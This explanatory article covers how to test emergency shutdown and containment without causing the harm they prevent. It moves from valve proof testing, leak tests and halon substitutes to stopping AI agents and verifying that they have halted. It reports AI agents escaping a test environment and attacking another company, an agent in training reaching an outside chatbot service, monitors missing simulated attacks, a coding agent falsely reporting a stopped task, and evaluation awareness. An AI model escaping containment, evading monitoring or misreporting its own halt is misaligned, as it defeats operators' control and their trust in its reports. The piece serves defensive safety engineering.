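# Testing emergency shutdown and containment for AI without causing the harm they prevent

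## What has to work in an emergency, and why it is hard to test

An emergency stop is any mechanism that quickly halts a system when it becomes dangerous. Examples include the red button at the foot of an escalator and the automatic shutdown in a refinery, where sensors, a controller and valves bring the plant to a safe state once a pressure or temperature crosses a limit. Containment means barriers that keep a hazard inside a boundary, such as the sealed laboratory around a dangerous virus. For AI, an emergency stop halts a system's computation or actions, or cuts off its access to other systems, and containment keeps its actions inside an environment chosen by its operators.

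Politicians and journalists mostly call an emergency shutdown mechanism for AI a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term for anything that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event, from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a data centre.

Stopping a machine safely can also take more than cutting its power. The legal scholar Perez (2026) compares several kinds of machine in *The Law of Stop*. An escalator can halt at once with little risk to its riders. A chemical plant in mid-reaction holds heat and pressure in check, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that the shutdown should prevent, so trained operators shut it down in a fixed order. On a railway, halting one train affects the trains behind it. Machinery standards allow for these differences. One category of stop removes power immediately,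 while another removes it only after the machine has come to a controlled halt.

### Faults that stay hidden

An emergency stop does nothing almost all the time, so its faults are easy to miss. When a lift breaks, the next passenger notices. A smoke alarm with a dead battery looks the same as a working one, and the household discovers the fault only during a fire, if at all.

According to *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, a report from the US National Fire Protection Association, hardwired alarms operated in 94% of the fires large enough to trigger them, and battery-powered alarms in only 81%. Power problems were the most common cause of failure. Of the alarms that failed, 43% had missing or disconnected batteries and 25% had dead ones, according to Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing malfunctioning smoke alarms*.

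A hidden failure is a fault that leaves a safety mechanism unable to act and shows only in a test or an emergency. Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains the consequence for industrial plants in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*. Some faults reveal themselves by shutting the plant down for no reason or by tripping a diagnostic check. The others accumulate until someone finds and repairs them, so the longer a mechanism goes without a test, the more likely it is that one of them has already disabled it.

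Engineers therefore carry out proof tests, which are periodic tests meant to reveal hidden failures. A proof test's value depends on its coverage, the share of hidden failures it would reveal. Pressing the button on a smoke alarm shows that the battery and horn work, but it would not reveal that paint over the vents was keeping smoke out of the sensor.

Plant operators often cannot stage an emergency to get full test coverage, and HSE gives several reasons. Testing a canister of explosion-suppression powder uses it up. Some components do not allow the usual test while the process is running, and testing others would expose workers to dangerous pressure or to toxic or flammable material. These cases show three ways a full test can do harm, all of which have counterparts in AI.

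A full test of a containment barrier can release the hazard, because it requires putting something dangerous behind the barrier. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that evaluators sometimes deliberately relax safeguards to observe behaviour the safeguards would suppress. If the outer barrier then has a flaw, the test can cause an accident, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company.

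Testing a shutdown can also interrupt a service people depend on. Shutdowns often cut off more than their operators would like. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, as Perez recounts. That was a real order, but a full rehearsal on live users would have cut them off from the same models.

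A test can also damage or disable the mechanism itself. The powder canister is an obvious example. If someone has to switch off a protection for a test, that leaves a gap in protection until someone remembers to switch it back on. In a computer system, cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need to learn what happened.

### The stop chain

An emergency stop depends on five steps, here called the stop chain. Something must detect the danger, a person or program must decide to stop the system, the command must go out and reach the right place, the system must halt, and someone must confirm that it has halted. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work.

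Detection fails when a monitor misses an event or misreads it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks designed for the purpose, half went unnoticed in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight of the 40 every time. OpenAI found misreadings after one of its agents in training reached a public chatbot service on 20 September 2026. When an agent did not get the information it was seeking, the monitoring had in some cases treated the attempt at outside access as failed, even though requests had already gone out, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian report based on the company's account.

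People may not decide to stop a machine even when the danger is in plain sight. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez describes surveillance video in which riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped someone in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Professionals also hesitate. Rules require pilots to abandon an unstable landing approach, but they do so in only about 3% of cases.

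In the September incident at OpenAI, the monitor raised an alert after about 15 minutes, and a human reviewer started work three minutes later. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours. It is unclear from the published account how much of that time was spent deciding and how much carrying out the decision, but most of the delay evidently came after detection. According to Axios, OpenAI's responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

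A command can fail to reach the parts that act on it. In 2017, malware later named Triton accidentally shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant, which is the only reason investigators found it. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the safety controllers, which sit between the sensors and the shutdown valves. With those controllers corrupted, working sensors and valves would have been useless.

Halting and confirming often fail together, which leaves the operator falsely reassured. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how three widely used coding agents stop a background task. In all five runs, one agent reported success and deleted the task from its list while the process kept running. Another stopped its task precisely, and the third had no stop tool. Five runs are few, but they are enough to show that a success message is poor evidence of a halt. Confirmation can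 also fail on its own. If the system has stopped but nobody can show it, an anxious operator may use a blunter stop unnecessarily.

### What an AI agent is made of

A model is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. By itself, it can only take in text or other data and produce output. As Perez explains, a model asked to send an email outputs a request to send one, and the email goes out only if another program carries out the request. That program, called the harness, connects the model to its tools and performs its actions. The model, harness and tools together make an agent, which can take actions as well as give answers.

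The harness uses credentials (passwords and digital keys) to get into accounts and services. Whether the model accepts an order to stop or argues against it, what happens next depends on what the harness can still do. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* says that a convincing instruction to stop does little if the agent can keep using its tools.

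Operators usually contain an AI agent by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends robust sandboxes for riskier deployments, with network connections denied by default where possible. The agency also warns organisations against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards.

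An evaluation is a judgement of a system against set criteria, based on tests. Lu argues that evaluating an agent differs from testing ordinary software because an agent can change its approach partway through a test it is failing. It can plan again, try another tool, pass work to another agent or find a route that the testers did not foresee. It may also recognise or suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

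### Stopping one agent, and what remains

Suppose a company sets an agent to work on its overdue invoices. The agent can read email and send payment instructions to the bank. It starts a helper agent to chase missing documents, launches a script to rename files, and schedules a reminder run for midnight. Then a monitor flags a payment to an unfamiliar account, and the employee on duty decides to stop the job.

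*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a working mechanism for roughly this step in OpenAI's research systems. Every job has an identifier, and each time the job needs output from a model, the servers running the model check with a central service, called Control Room, whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitor sends a termination request with that identifier, and the servers refuse the job's later requests. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the servers briefly store recent permissions to cope with the traffic. If Control Room breaks down, the servers refuse all requests, which is the safe way to fail but interrupts all the research that depends on the service.

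The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI as saying that after this interval "further progress is no longer possible". That is right about the model's output but too strong about everything the agent has set in motion, because the mechanism blocks requests to the model and does not stop the job's own code.

In the invoice example, the payment instruction is already with the bank, and halting the agent does not recall it. Someone has to find out whether the payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* makes this point with a similar example. The script keeps renaming files because it runs without the model, and the midnight run is still scheduled. The helper may also continue, especially if it uses a different provider's model, and other copies of the agent's model still serve other customers.

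It is easy to forget the credentials an agent may have passed to its helpers. Cancelling the agent's own key does not help if a helper's key still works. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking a credential should also invalidate every credential derived from it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests a recursive shutdown, in which the main agent signals its helpers to stop when it stops, and time limits on helpers in case the signal never arrives. The time limit seems more reliable because it does not depend on a message from an agent that may already be misbehaving.

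The order of these steps can matter as much as it does in a chemical plant. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. If the operator stops the agent first, the program will start the task. The operator has to disable the program beforehand, which requires a record of what the agent has started, kept where the agent cannot edit it.

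Choosing a different place to intervene replaces one problem with another. Perez lists six places where an operator can halt an agentic system: the model, the connections to tools, the server running the harness, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. If the operator cuts off one tool, the harness may route the task through another. Shutting down the harness's server leaves the model available to everyone else who uses it. Cutting the power can't recall messages the system has already sent.

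Dealing with a program's effects is a separate job from halting it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends fixed clean-up rules that cancel outstanding requests, revoke access, close sessions and, where an action cannot be cancelled, record what would compensate for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts the ability to reverse an agent's actions as part of interruptibility, along with the ability to pause, redirect and stop them. Reversal has limits, though, because a shutdown cannot recover information that has already left the boundary.

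Lu wants an independent verifier to handle the last link, confirmation. It would look for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access, using records that neither the agent nor the shutdown software can alter. This check is much easier than the agent's own work, because a verifier can detect that an agent's process is still running without understanding how the agent reconciles invoices. But the check covers only what the verifier has been set up to look for.

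### Four ways to test less than the whole emergency

Because a full test may do harm, engineers use four main methods that each leave out a different part of it. The smoke alarm is again the example.

| Method | What the testers do | With a smoke alarm | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test | Operate some parts of the mechanism for real | Press the test button | The other parts, and the connections to them |
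| Dry run | Carry out the procedure with its harmful or costly last step disconnected | Leave the house as if it were burning, without calling the fire brigade | The last step |
| Test with a substitute | Use a harmless thing in place of the real hazard | Spray artificial smoke at the sensor | Whatever the hazard does that the substitute does not |
| Replay of recorded events | Feed data from a past event to the detector, or to the people who decide | Run sensor readings from a real fire through the alarm's circuit | Any reaction by the hazard to the response |

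For the invoice agent, a partial test might revoke one spare credential and check that the bank's system refuses it. This would not test whether the monitor would have raised the alert. In a dry run, staff could work from an invented alert up to the shutdown order and send the order to a log file. This would show whether the person on duty knows whom to call, but not whether the agent halts.

Replaying recorded agent activity is a suitable way to test detection. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the July breach, and replaying the records could support a claim like that. But a replay cannot show how live agents might change their behaviour in response to a different monitor.

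In a stop drill, operators give running agents harmless work, order them to stop, and have the result checked independently. Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* describes a drill in which an agent makes simulated changes to a network, with a supplier notification pending and an account update queued. An employee withdraws the agent's permission halfway through, and someone then checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials stopped working and the delegated tasks ended. Because only the work is simulated, the drill tests a real stop, but not on an agent that is doing something dangerous and perhaps working around the stop.

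## Testing a stop mechanism in parts

The emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant is the easiest example for understanding partial tests. It stays open, perhaps for years, until it has to close in an emergency to cut off the flow through a pipe.

*An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes* (Kriescher, 2025) describes a common design for a shutdown valve. A small electrically operated valve, the solenoid valve, feeds compressed air to an actuator, and the air pressure holds the main valve open against a spring. When the safety controller cuts the electrical signal, the solenoid valve lets the air out. The spring then pushes the actuator back, which turns a ball with a hole through it until the solid side blocks the pipe. A loss of power or air also closes the valve, which stops the plant and reveals the fault. Faults that keep the valve open stay hidden. Unlike modern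 sensors and controllers, these valves do not check themselves while they work.

A shutdown valve can fail dangerously by staying open, stopping partway, closing too slowly, or leaking once closed. Fully closing the valve to test it stops the flow and usually production. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, add that every shutdown and restart of a plant carries some risk. Operators of plants that run continuously therefore use a partial stroke test. They move the valve a short way towards closed, typically 5% to 20% of its travel, and let it reopen before this disturbs the process much.

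### What a partial stroke reveals

If the valve moves during a partial stroke, the solenoid valve has released its air, the actuator works and the stem that turns the ball is not stuck. In the maintenance records that Kriescher collected, about 70% of failures to close were valves stuck in the open position, which a partial stroke can detect. In the rest, the valve started to move but did not finish, which a partial stroke would miss. A partial stroke also does not test how long the valve takes to close fully or whether it seals.

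A leak does not always matter. Kriescher argues that cutting the flow to a trickle is enough for many safety functions, and that company standards often require a tight seal whether or not the function needs one. Where a leak does matter, it needs a separate test. *Krav til rapportering av barrierer*, the reporting rules of the Norwegian petroleum safety regulator Havtil, lists a closing test and a leak test as separate items for the shutdown valves on risers, the pipes that connect an offshore platform to the seabed.

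Partial strokes have their own hazards. Some operators fit a mechanical collar to stop the valve from travelling too far, but while the collar is on, the valve cannot close in a real emergency. An operator can instead interrupt the solenoid's power by hand, but if they hold the switch too long or the solenoid valve fails to reset, the valve closes completely and shuts down the plant. Frequent strokes also wear out components, although Rausand and Lundteigen note that the strokes help keep seals from sticking.

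### The average chance of failure

To decide how often operators should test the valve, engineers estimate its average probability of failure on demand, where a "demand" is a real emergency that requires it to act.

Suppose the valve has just passed a perfect test, and that hidden failures occur at random at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance that one has occurred after t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. So the chance of finding the valve dead starts at zero and climbs in a nearly straight line until the next test, T hours later, when it reaches λT. An emergency could come at any point along that line, so the average is

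(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

Put another way, a failure that occurs between two tests will on average occur halfway through, and then lie hidden for T/2 hours.

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* takes this formula from part 6 of IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems that depend on electronics and software. A companion standard, IEC 61511, covers the process industries. Both standards grade a safety function by its average probability of failure on demand. A probability between 0.01 and 0.1 meets safety integrity level 1, and one between 0.001 and 0.01 meets the stricter level 2.

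Suppose a valve has hidden failures at a rate of λ = 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or one in about 57 years. That is 2,000 failures per billion hours, which is rather poor but plausible, since Kriescher found rates from about 200 to 2,500 in industry databases. With a perfect full test every five years (43,800 hours), the valve's average probability of failing in an emergency is 2×10⁻⁶ × 43,800 / 2 = 0.044, or about one in 23. Late in the fifth year, the probability is nearly twice that.

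### Adding partial tests

A partial test reveals only some of the hidden failures. Call its coverage C. Failures that it can reveal occur at the rate Cλ and last until the next partial test, so they contribute CλT1/2, where T1 is the time between partial tests. All other hidden failures occur at the rate (1−C)λ and last until the next full test, after an interval T2. The average is the sum:

CλT1/2 + (1−C)λT2/2

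If the operators of the example valve add a partial stroke every month (730 hours) with 60% coverage, the failures it can reveal contribute 0.6 × 2×10⁻⁶ × 730 / 2 = 0.0004. The rest contribute 0.4 × 2×10⁻⁶ × 43,800 / 2 = 0.0175. The total is about 0.018, less than half the original 0.044, and nearly all of it comes from the 40% of failures that the partial stroke cannot reveal.

| Test plan | From failures a partial stroke can reveal | From all other hidden failures | Total |
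|---|---|---|---|
| Full test every five years | 0.0263 | 0.0175 | 0.0438 |
| The same, plus a partial stroke every year | 0.0053 | 0.0175 | 0.0228 |
| The same, plus a partial stroke every month | 0.0004 | 0.0175 | 0.0180 |
| The same, plus a partial stroke every hour | under 0.0001 | 0.0175 | 0.0175 |
| Full test every two and a half years, partial stroke every month | 0.0004 | 0.0088 | 0.0092 |

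A yearly partial stroke provides about 80% of the improvement that partial strokes can bring here. Going from monthly to hourly partial strokes adds wear and almost no further improvement. Halving the interval between full tests helps far more, and it is the only plan in the table that brings the valve's probability of failure below 0.01. Even then, the whole safety function might not reach level 2, because the sensors and the controller add their own chances of failure.

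HSE's example shows the same pattern. It divides a valve's failures into four kinds. A partial stroke would reveal two of them, which account for 56% of all failures. With a full test every four years, the valve's average probability of failure on demand is 0.032. Adding partial strokes every three months reduces this to 0.015, and even more frequent partial strokes could not reduce it below 0.014. HSE warns against using its illustrative failure rates for a real plant.

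HSE also gives a rule of thumb that there should be, on average, far fewer than one emergency between tests. Otherwise real emergencies will reveal hidden failures before the tests do. For a valve with partial tests, the relevant interval is the one between full tests, even if the valve has a partial stroke every month.

Rausand and Lundteigen point out that some companies introduce partial strokes to save money, lengthening the interval between full tests until the calculated average returns to its earlier value. In the example, monthly partial strokes would let the operators extend that interval from five years to about twelve and still report an average of 0.044. That is legitimate if the coverage really is 60%, but if it is 21%, the true average is about 0.086.

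### How much a test covers

Coverage is the least understood number in the formula. Kriescher says that early editions of both standards omitted it, that later ones require it but offer little guidance, and that many operators still leave it out. Leaving it out means assuming that the test finds every failure. HSE expects calculations to be based on what the tests actually reveal, but it has seen periodic tests that miss some of the failures counted as detectable in the calculation.

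Rausand and Lundteigen show one way to estimate the coverage of a partial stroke test. They list the kinds of failure, give each a share of the total, and judge how much of each kind the test would reveal. In their example, the test reveals all the hidden failures where the valve does not start to move (32% of the total) or starts late (16%), and 70% of those where it travels too slowly (24%). It reveals none of the failures where the valve stops short (8%) or leaks (20%). This gives a coverage of 65%, which they multiply by 0.89, a checklist score for how far to trust the test's readings, to get 58%. The shares come partly from a failure database and partly from expert judgement, so the result is a little less precise than it looks.

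In a master's thesis on real valves at Statoil's Kollsnes gas plant in Norway, Berge calculated partial-stroke coverage of between 21% and 74%, depending on the valve and the commercial test system. For the same ball valve, coverage was 21% with one system and 56% with another, partly because the weaker system moved the main valve by another route and did not test the solenoid valve that a real emergency shutdown relies on. In the worked example, coverage of 21% would give an average of 0.035 and coverage of 74% would give 0.012, so the choice of test system could change the average about threefold.

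Berge also found that the plant's yearly full tests seemed too infrequent for level 2. Even with partial strokes, the valves would have needed a full test every 0.54 to 0.89 years. Berge calculated these intervals from an analysis of possible failures and says they depend heavily on the assumptions.

Even a full closure test can miss some failures. Kriescher analysed records of 387 valves with about 54 million combined operating hours and put the coverage of a full closure without a leak test at 81% to 87%. This is the best field evidence among these figures, but Kriescher derived it from counts of each kind of recorded failure, assuming that a full closure would reveal every valve that fails to close or closes late, and did not directly measure what tests catch. In practice, testers usually infer closure from a position indicator, which can read "closed" when the ball inside has not fully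 turned. Published estimates for the same kind of test range from 35% to 90%, though some of the low ones assume that the valve has to seal tightly.

Test conditions also matter, because a valve that closes in an empty pipe may not close against full pressure and flow. A trade article in Process Industry Informer estimates that a partial stroke gives 60% coverage, and that adding a full stroke raises this to 70%, or to 90% if done under operating conditions. On those figures, closing the valve fully adds less coverage with the plant down than under load.

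Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, argue that only a test in real conditions counts as a full test. But Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, point out that nobody would want to test an offshore platform's fire detectors by starting a fire.

So a third group of failures remains, which even the supposedly full test misses and which last until someone replaces or completely overhauls the valve. Suppose they are 10% of the total in the worked example, and the valve stays in service for twenty years. They alone would contribute 0.1 × 2×10⁻⁶ × 175,200 / 2 = 0.0175, and the overall average would rise from 0.018 to 0.031.

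Test records can help estimate a partial test's coverage. In an example from Brissaud and colleagues, oxygen sensors in a fire-prevention system had a partial test every three months and a full test every year. Partial tests found 16 failures and full tests found 35. The estimated coverage of the partial tests is 42%. This is higher than their 31% share of the 51 failures, because some of the failures found at the yearly test had occurred in the preceding three months, and a partial test would have caught them too.

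All of these figures assume that the tester performs the test correctly. Kriescher asked several experts to estimate the chance of human error in a proof test. With a good procedure, decent conditions and a competent tester, their average was about 1.4%. With unfavourable conditions it was 35%, and individual estimates went as high as 84%. The experts clearly disagreed on the number, but the gap between good and bad conditions is large enough to outweigh many of the differences between test methods.

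### When failures are not independent

The formula also assumes that failures are random and occur at a constant rate, and that repairs are quick and leave the valve as good as new. Rausand and Lundteigen say the usual assumptions about perfect tests are not realistic, but are sometimes close enough to reality.

Underwater equipment is a case where they may not be. Dan and Liu, in *Performance assessment of subsea safety systems subject to heterogeneous failure modes*, point out that subsea valves degrade, so older ones are more likely to fail, and that repairs often have to wait because the valves are hard to reach. Results for safety barriers also varied widely between Norwegian offshore facilities in 2025, according to Havtil, so an industry-wide λ may not describe any particular plant very well.

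The most damaging assumption to get wrong is that parts fail independently. Plants often put two shutdown valves in the same pipe, so that either can stop the flow. If each has the example's λ and a perfect test every five years, and they fail independently, the chance that both have failed after t hours is about (λt)². The average over the interval is (λT)²/3, or 0.0026, about one-seventeenth of the average for a single valve.

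But the valves may share a cause of failure. They may come from the same faulty batch or sit in the same corrosive fluid, or a technician may make the same mistake on both. Engineers call these common-cause failures and often represent them with a factor β, the fraction of failures that affect both valves. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives such factors based on operating experience in the petroleum industry.

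Shared failures behave like those of a single valve, so if β is, for illustration, 10%, they contribute 0.1 × 0.044 = 0.0044. Independent failures contribute about 0.0021, so the total is 0.0065, two and a half times the figure for independent valves. Adding a third identical valve would nearly eliminate the independent part but would not reduce the 0.0044 from shared failures.

In the oxygen-sensor case, partial tests with only 42% coverage cut the system's average probability of failure by a factor of five, from 0.0103 to 0.0021. Moving the same three partial tests to later in the year, when more failures have built up, reduced it by about another 10%. The gain was large because the system needed only two of its six sensors, so it failed only if five had failed at once. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and Brissaud and colleagues list common-cause failures among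 the things still to add. Including shared faults would probably make the improvement much smaller.

One partial remedy is to test the two valves at different times, which Lundteigen and Rausand call staggered testing. A technician who damages one valve during a test, or leaves it switched off afterwards, is less likely to repeat the mistake on the other valve on the same day. One valve also stays available while the other is being tested. Lundteigen and Rausand concede that some people find the idea more academic than practical because it is harder to schedule.

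### The parts of an AI stop

Like a shutdown valve, an AI agent's emergency stop has parts that are easy to test and parts that are not. Checking that the system accepts a halt command is like a partial-stroke test. Operators can send the command to an idle spare agent and check whether the control service acknowledges it. This test could run every hour using few resources, and it would reveal an expired credential, a broken network connection or a control service outage.

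A full test must check that all activity ends. For the invoice agent, this includes the helper, the script, the midnight run and any keys that still work. The coding agent that wrongly reported success in Li and colleagues' runs would have passed a check on the command every time. That check has zero coverage of this fault, so running it more often does not help. The fault would remain until somebody looked for the process itself.

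The structure carries over better than the numbers do. Software does not wear out as valves do, and λ poorly describes faults introduced when someone changes the harness, adds a tool or alters a permission. It makes more sense to repeat the full test after such changes than on a fixed schedule. Common-cause failure is also likely to be worse than it is for valves, because a thousand servers running the same stop code share its bugs and can all fail together.

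The route a test takes matters as much as it did at Kollsnes. If a real stop starts when a monitor sends a termination request, an engineer who ends the agent's process from an administrator's console tests a different route. That test could pass even if the monitor's request were broken.

Backup stops also need separate tests. Lundteigen and Rausand describe oil and gas valves that receive a closing signal from two shutdown systems, each through its own solenoid valve. When both signals arrive together and the valve closes, it can be hard to tell whether both solenoid valves responded. Similarly, if an operator revokes an agent's credentials and blocks its access to the model at the same moment, the agent may stop even though one of the two measures did nothing. To check that each stop works, the operator has to give the agent harmless work and try each one alone.

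## Testing containment with a harmless substitute

Engineers can partly test a shutdown valve by moving it partway. A barrier can't be tested this way, so testers put a harmless substitute for the hazard behind it. How reliably the result applies to the real hazard depends on how closely the substitute resembles it.

| Barrier | What it faces in an emergency | What testers use instead | What they measure |
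|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear containment building | Steam carrying radioactive material | Compressed air | The share of the air that leaks out in a day |
| Room with a gas fire-suppression system | The suppression gas, which has to stay in | Air from a fan in the doorway | The airflow needed to hold a set pressure |
| Laboratory fume hood | Toxic vapour | A tracer gas | The concentration at a mannequin's face |
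| Antivirus program | Malware | A harmless string of text | Whether the program raises an alert |

### Air in place of radioactive steam

In a serious reactor accident, a pipe breaks and hot water flashes into steam, which carries radioactive material from damaged fuel into the containment building. Operators test the building with compressed air instead. Appendix J to Part 50 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires three types of leak test. Type A pressurises the whole building, Type B covers seals such as those around hatches and cables, and Type C covers the valves that close off pipes running through the wall.

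One plant's specification, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC, limits leakage to 0.1% of the weight of the building's atmosphere per day. For every 100 tonnes of air inside, 100 kilograms may escape. Testers cannot collect the escaping air, so they calculate the loss from the air that remains. In a fixed volume, the mass of air is proportional to its absolute pressure divided by its absolute temperature, which gives

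fraction lost = 1 − (P2/T2)/(P1/T1)

At this plant's peak accident pressure, 47 pounds per square inch above atmospheric, a leak at the limit lowers the pressure by only about 0.06 pounds per square inch in a day. If the air inside warmed by 0.3°C in that time, the pressure would not fall, so testers need to measure the temperature accurately throughout the building.

The air is at the same pressure as the steam, which pushes it through the same gaps, but it is not as hot. The plant's limit is for a mixture of steam and air at 271°F (133°C). At that temperature, a rubber seal may soften or a steel frame may expand, changing the size of a gap. Testing with air probably overestimates the leakage of radioactive particles, because they can stick to the walls of a crack that air passes through.

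The condition of the building matters as much as what goes into it. Appendix J requires operators to put pipes and equipment in a state as close as practical to that of an accident, for instance vented, drained or flooded. The plant's specification also requires them to close the isolation valves by the normal means. If technicians first tightened each valve by hand, the building would be in better condition for the test than in an accident. For the same reason, the specification sets separate limits for leakage before and after repairs. The "as found" leakage must be below the full limit, and the "as left" leakage must be no more than three-quarters of it.

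The NRC's specification for another plant allowed 15 years between a whole-building (Type A) test in April 1992 and the next one. By the reasoning used for valves, a leak that only a Type A test can reveal, such as a corroded spot in the steel liner, would go undetected for half that time on average. Seals and isolation valves have their own tests in between.

### A fan in place of halon

Halon 1301 is a gas that puts out fires without soaking or corroding equipment. It has to stay in the room long enough to keep the fire from restarting, and installers used to check this by releasing the gas. These tests found many faults. AXA XL's *Door Fan Testing for Enclosure Integrity* (2020) cites a 1985 survey in which 36% of such halon systems failed their first acceptance test.

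But halon destroys the ozone layer, and *Tests of Halon 1301 Test Gas Simulants* (Carhart, Leonard and colleagues, 1989) cites estimates that most halon emissions came from testing fire-protection systems. The US Navy required a full discharge of every new system installed in its ships' machinery spaces. It did not accept any substitute gas, because nobody had checked the available ones against halon. R-12, the substitute that private companies had mostly used, had turned out to flow and leak differently from halon.

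Carhart and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory released halon and two candidate gases in turn into a sealed 3.7-metre cubic test room, at a concentration of 5%. They then opened a hole near the floor and later another of the same size near the ceiling. The mixture of halon and air is heavier than air, so it flows out of the lower hole while fresh air enters at the top. The boundary between the two sinks through the room, and anything above it is no longer protected.

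The boundary sank at nearly the same speed with sulphur hexafluoride, a heavy and unreactive gas, as with halon. The times differed by at most 10%. The boundary took nearly 50% longer to sink with R-22, a refrigerant.

Their formula for the leak explains why. Simplified for two equal holes, the time the boundary takes to sink from height H to height h is

t = 2F(√H − √h) / (A√(2gd)), with d = (ρ − ρ₀)/(ρ + ρ₀)

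where F is the floor area, A is the effective area of the lower hole, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of the gas mixture and ρ₀ is the density of air. The only term that depends on the gas is d. At 5%, the halon mixture is about 21% heavier than air, the sulphur hexafluoride mixture 20% and the R-22 mixture 10%. Those densities predict that sulphur hexafluoride should take 1% longer than halon and R-22 about 40% longer, which is fairly close to what the experiment found.

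Testing with R-22 overestimates how long a room will hold halon, which is dangerous because a leaky room could pass. A room that kept R-22 in for ten minutes would lose halon in about seven.

The test that eventually replaced halon discharges uses no special gas. According to Infiltec, the company that developed it, testers mount a fan in the doorway to measure the total area of the holes in the room. They then assume the worst possible arrangement of those holes and calculate how fast the suppression gas would leak out.

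Suppose a server room has a floor area of 20 square metres, a height of 3 metres, and equipment up to 2 metres high. The fan has to blow in 0.25 cubic metres of air per second to keep the room 10 pascals above the pressure outside. At that pressure, air flows through a gap at √(2 × 10/1.2), or about 4.1 metres per second, where 1.2 is the density of air in kilograms per cubic metre. The gaps therefore have an effective area of 0.25/4.1 = 0.061 square metres. In the worst case, half of that area is at the floor and half at the ceiling, and the formula gives about five minutes before the halon boundary sinks to the top of the equipment.

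According to ORR Protection's *Power Generation*, the US standard for the gases that replaced halon requires at least 85% of the adjusted minimum design concentration to remain for ten minutes at the height of the highest combustible material. The server room fails this requirement. Sealing half the gaps would double the time, and the room would just pass.

The fan measures the area of the leaks but not their location, so the calculation assumes the worst. The naval tests show how cautious this assumption can be. While only the lower hole was open, the concentration at the ceiling fell only slightly in more than fourteen minutes. Once the upper hole was also open, the average concentration in the room dropped steeply. A room with all its gaps at one level could therefore fail the door-fan test and still hold its gas well.

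Another advantage is that testers can repeat it. Retrotec's *Testing Enclosures* (2010) says that nobody repeated the discharge tests, and the rooms grew steadily leakier as people made new holes in them. It recommends a door-fan test every year and after any new hole. Retrotec sells test equipment, so it has an interest in frequent tests, but a halon discharge was plainly too expensive to repeat after every new hole.

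The door fan test doesn't check anything that happens before the gas is in the room. According to Forssell, Back and colleagues, also at the Naval Research Laboratory, a discharge test checks the discharge time, the initial concentration and whether the concentration lasts. The door fan test addresses only whether the concentration lasts, so a room could pass with an empty cylinder, a stuck valve or blocked nozzles. The calculation also assumes that the gas mixes well with the air. In a ship's engine room, full of machinery and several decks high, badly mixed halon would settle near the floor and leave the upper part unprotected from the start.

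According to ORR Protection, carbon dioxide systems still need a discharge test for acceptance, and a door fan test is a useful addition. For testing fire suppression in aircraft engines, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recommended discharging a gas called HFC-125 instead of halon.

### A tracer gas and a mannequin

A fume hood is a ventilated cabinet with a sliding window, called the sash. Chemists work through the opening while a fan draws air past them into the hood, so that vapour does not reach their faces. ASHRAE 110 is the American standard for testing fume hoods.

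In the procedure Smith describes in *Fume Hood Performance Tests*, a device inside the hood releases 4 litres of sulphur hexafluoride per minute, and a mannequin stands in front of the opening with a detector where its nose and mouth would be. The detector takes a reading every second for five minutes, with the mannequin at the left, the centre and the right. Testers also open and close the sash three times, because moving it disturbs the airflow and the ventilation needs a moment to adjust.

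ASHRAE 110 has no pass mark, according to Labconco's *What is ASHRAE 110-2016*. The trade association SEFA allows an average of 0.05 parts per million at the mannequin for a hood tested at the factory, and 0.10 for one in a laboratory. The release device emits the gas mixed with air at nearly 6,000 parts per million, so to meet the laboratory limit, the hood must dilute it more than 50,000-fold before it reaches the mannequin's face.

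That dilution makes the test relevant to other vapours. Air currents carry almost any gas with them, so a toxic vapour released at the same rate and from the same place should reach the chemist at roughly the same concentration as the tracer.

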